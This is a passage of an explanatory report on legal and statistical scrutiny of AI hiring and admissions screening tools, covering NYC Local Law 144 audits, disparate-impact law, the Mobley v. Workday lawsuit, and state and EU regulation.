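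A single algorithm may also keep choosing familiar kinds of candidates and learn little about others, a problem that Li and colleagues' exploration algorithm addresses. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to using a single algorithm. In simulations of hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate rankings again did better than one ordinary shared ranking, and pooling the initial information produced the best hires.

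Changing vendors may not provide independent judgements. The pymetrics records end in 2022, before employers began to use large language models widely for screening. Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, by elmerdata, describes a 2025 test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one benchmark, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found real similarity between them, but some variety when the instructions changed.

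Random selection would help even if every vendor's software rejected the same applicants. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first screen and see how they do. In an average pymetrics pool, the software rejects about 1,000 people, so passing 2% of them at random would add 20 full reviews. Someone whom the software rejected at ten such employers would then have an 18% chance of at least one full review.

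## Legally required audits and lawsuits

Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, but most employers and vendors disclose selection rates only when a law or a court requires it. Audit laws produce a few standard numbers about many tools, while a lawsuit can uncover much more detailed data about one vendor. Lawsuits take years, though, and the vendor can keep some of the evidence secret.

### What New York City requires

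New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them what characteristics the tool assesses. The law covers hiring and promotion, not university admissions.

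A tool is covered only if a computer determined at least some of its inputs or their weights. The employer must also use the output in one of three ways: as the only factor, as the factor with the most weight, or to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement. An employer's own rule that rejects every résumé without a degree is therefore exempt. A model whose score counts no more than a recruiter's rating is also exempt.

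The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

Using the median makes the published ratio look better than it would at a high threshold. If the average scores of two equally large groups differed by the gap estimated earlier for Black and White applicants at pymetrics, the ratio would be 0.89 at the median and 0.67 at a threshold that only 1% of White applicants passed.

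The city's rule includes an example in which a vendor pools applicants from several employers. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men, a ratio of 0.79. By the test described earlier, the first difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.6), but the ratio is above four-fifths. The second ratio is below four-fifths, but the difference could easily be due to chance (z is about 0.9). Neither would count as adverse impact. The city doesn't require a significance test, and an auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, such as Native American women in this example.

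Several employers can rely on one shared audit if each contributes any past data it has. Pooling the data makes estimates for small groups less erratic, but it can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records. An employer's published ratio may also be based mostly on other companies' applicants.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. A rejected applicant might still use that number in a discrimination suit.

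### Employers that publish nothing

Few employers have published audits. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reports that an early search, helped by tips from lawyers and auditors, found audit results from five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

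A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may have no such tool, or it may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who were free to ignore a moderately biased recommendation reproduced its bias almost exactly, which suggests that an employer's claim that its recruiters give the score little weight deserves scepticism. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

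The penalties give employers little reason to interpret the law broadly. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. Thirty days of use would cost at most $44,000 for the missing audit, plus any fines for failing to notify candidates. A large company might reasonably worry more about being sued over a bad ratio than about being fined for not publishing it.

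Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints, and just three of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law reached the right place. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because an applicant who never received the required notice is unlikely to know that software scored them. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

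### Disparate-impact law and who enforces it

Federal law goes further than disclosure. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other characteristics, a hiring practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
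3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refused to adopt.

For age discrimination, the employer has an easier defence and needs only a reasonable factor other than age.

Weak validation could hurt an employer at the second step, because a model tested only on its agreement with past recruiters has not been shown to predict good work. At the third step, an applicant could cite research such as Li and colleagues' test, in which one version of the exploration algorithm, without seeing race or gender, chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did. The employer would presumably reply that the hiring rates in that study were estimates.

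In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact charges. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but they have to find and pay for the evidence that a federal investigator might have collected. The four-fifths rule, however, comes from guidelines that agencies issued in 1978 and could withdraw without Congress. Withdrawing them would not affect New York City, which defines the impact ratio in its own rule.

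Rejected PhD applicants have much less protection than rejected job applicants. Title VI bars race discrimination by universities that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against unintended disparities under their own regulations, but the Justice Department repealed its rules on such disparities in December 2025.

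### The claims against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American disparate-impact case against a screening vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

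The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In the court's later *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether employment law could apply to a software vendor. Mobley offered three theories. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers. She accepted that it could be the employers' agent and did not need to decide whether it was an indirect employer.

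Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that an employer delegates a traditional part of its job if it lets software reject some applicants and recommend others. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, where the company that made the spreadsheet has taken no part in the decision. She also considered a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers unaware of the design would lack intent, so without agent liability nobody could be sued for intentional discrimination.

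Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because being aware of a disparity is not the same as intending it, but she let the disparate-impact claims proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claim is plausible, so Lin did not find that Workday's software is biased or even that it rejected Mobley.

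One hundred rejections are hard to interpret without knowing how selective the jobs were. Fuller and colleagues' figures imply that about 2% of applicants for a corporate job got an interview. At that rate, someone making 100 independent applications would have a 13% chance of getting no interviews. The plaintiffs' figures suggest much better odds. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6%. At that rate, the chance of getting no offers from 100 independent applications would be 0.04%. But the average probably includes many jobs that are easier to get than the ones Mobley wanted, and an applicant's results are never fully independent. Someone with an unusually long run of rejections is also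 more likely to sue.

### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Two months later, she included in the group applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

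Workday then argued that the age discrimination law protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had read the law that way in other cases. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse her after a final judgment.

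By then the case had grown to four named plaintiffs and included claims of sex discrimination. On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed even for applicants and jobs in other states. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*), and Workday did not dispute this, according to HR Dive. If the ruling stands, other vendors based in California could face similar claims from applicants across the country.

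The same order allowed a disability claim based on proxies to proceed. One plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or a gap in employment. Lin dismissed two new claims, one that the tools discriminated against Asian Americans and one that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to screen its own job applicants. Both went beyond the changes to the complaint that she had permitted, so she did not decide whether either had merit.

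Workday denies wrongdoing. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) quotes Workday's statement that its technology considers only job qualifications and that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups. Sellers also repeats a widely reported figure of 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software. Employers can use Workday to record recruiters' decisions, so this figure is not a count of rejections by AI.

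### The class hearing in March 2027

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which would include everyone who fits a class's definition unless they opt out. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

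A class needs a common question that the court can answer for everyone at once. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which compare applications with a job's requirements, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings. Workday replies that two companies built these features from different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined the collective. The pymetrics records partly support Workday's objection, because the disparities in them varied greatly between positions, but they also show that a single vendor's models can share inputs across many employers.

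Workday also points out that, in the plaintiffs' declarations, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect. Most applicants are unsuccessful almost everywhere they apply, so both sets of employers would produce mainly rejections even if the software halved one group's chances. A useful comparison would need each group's selection rate at both sets of employers, among similar applicants and jobs.

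Workday says the data contained no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Law360 reported that in January 2026 Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could represent a class, and said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

### What discovery has and has not opened

In discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and data from the other. This could reveal real applicants' scores and demographic groups, the feature settings at each employer and what recruiters did next, none of which matched-résumé tests can provide. Time stamps could show whether anyone opened a low-scoring file before rejecting it. With these records, an expert could calculate impact ratios for each job and check whether a score affected what happened to similar applicants.

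The plaintiffs have obtained only part of this from Workday. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not remove that protection. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain those data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

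Beeler ordered Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce and records from a federal programme that monitored government contractors. These documents may show whether Workday had reason to suspect a disparity, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring, but they are a poor substitute for its customers' selection rates.

The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their bias tests, since this would keep bad results private. Good results would also be private, so a vendor that wanted to cite its test results in its defence would probably have to disclose the details.

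### California, Colorado and the European Union

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The regulations also make the quality of an employer's bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim. From January 2027, separate state privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people when software replaces human judgement in hiring or admission to a course. Public and non-profit universities are generally exempt from the privacy rules.

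Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the start date once, and HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the law would take effect at the end of June.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or determines admission to education as high-risk. Providers of such software must document how it works, examine their training data for bias and design the software so that a person can oversee it. Organisations that use the software must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties do not include publishing selection rates, so the Act may leave regulators with better records than applicants or researchers. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission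 proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Limits on using race or sex in a correction

An employer that finds a disparity between races or sexes cannot lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. The separate thresholds that equalised selection rates or opportunity in the earlier examples would therefore probably be illegal in American hiring if the groups were defined by race or sex. Balanced shortlists are also risky, because the EEOC said in March 2025 that placing someone on a slate of candidates or leaving them off because of race or sex could be discrimination.

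The same protection applies to White applicants and men. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that courts cannot demand extra proof from members of a majority group. A language model that favours women or Black candidates, as several did in matched-résumé tests, could therefore expose an employer to a claim.

Employers have more freedom to change what they measure. They can remove an input that does not predict good work, collect better evidence from all applicants, or send a random sample of rejected files for full review. The law is less clear on whether they may use group data while training a model that then applies the same rule to everyone, as pymetrics did to limit adverse impact.

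Universities face similar limits after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case concerned undergraduates, but Title VI also covers graduate programmes at universities that take federal money. A screening model that used race as an input, as the Zucker School's did in its published test, would now be very hard to defend. Keir and colleagues' proposal to have a person review every Native American applicant's file could also be challenged, even though it adds scrutiny without lowering a threshold. A safer version would have a person review every file with an uncertain score, whatever the applicant's race.

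The Court still allows universities to consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if the university ties it to that person's character or abilities. Much of the software in the case reports did not read personal statements. A programme that shortlists applicants with such software may reject some before anyone reads these accounts.

The decision did not stop universities from calculating selection rates by race after admissions are complete. In August 2025, the Education Department announced the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement, a survey of applicants, admissions and enrolments by race and sex, including for some graduate and professional programmes. Its stated purpose is to detect racial preferences, but the same counts could reveal low impact ratios. The survey does not collect data on whether software or a person rejected each applicant.
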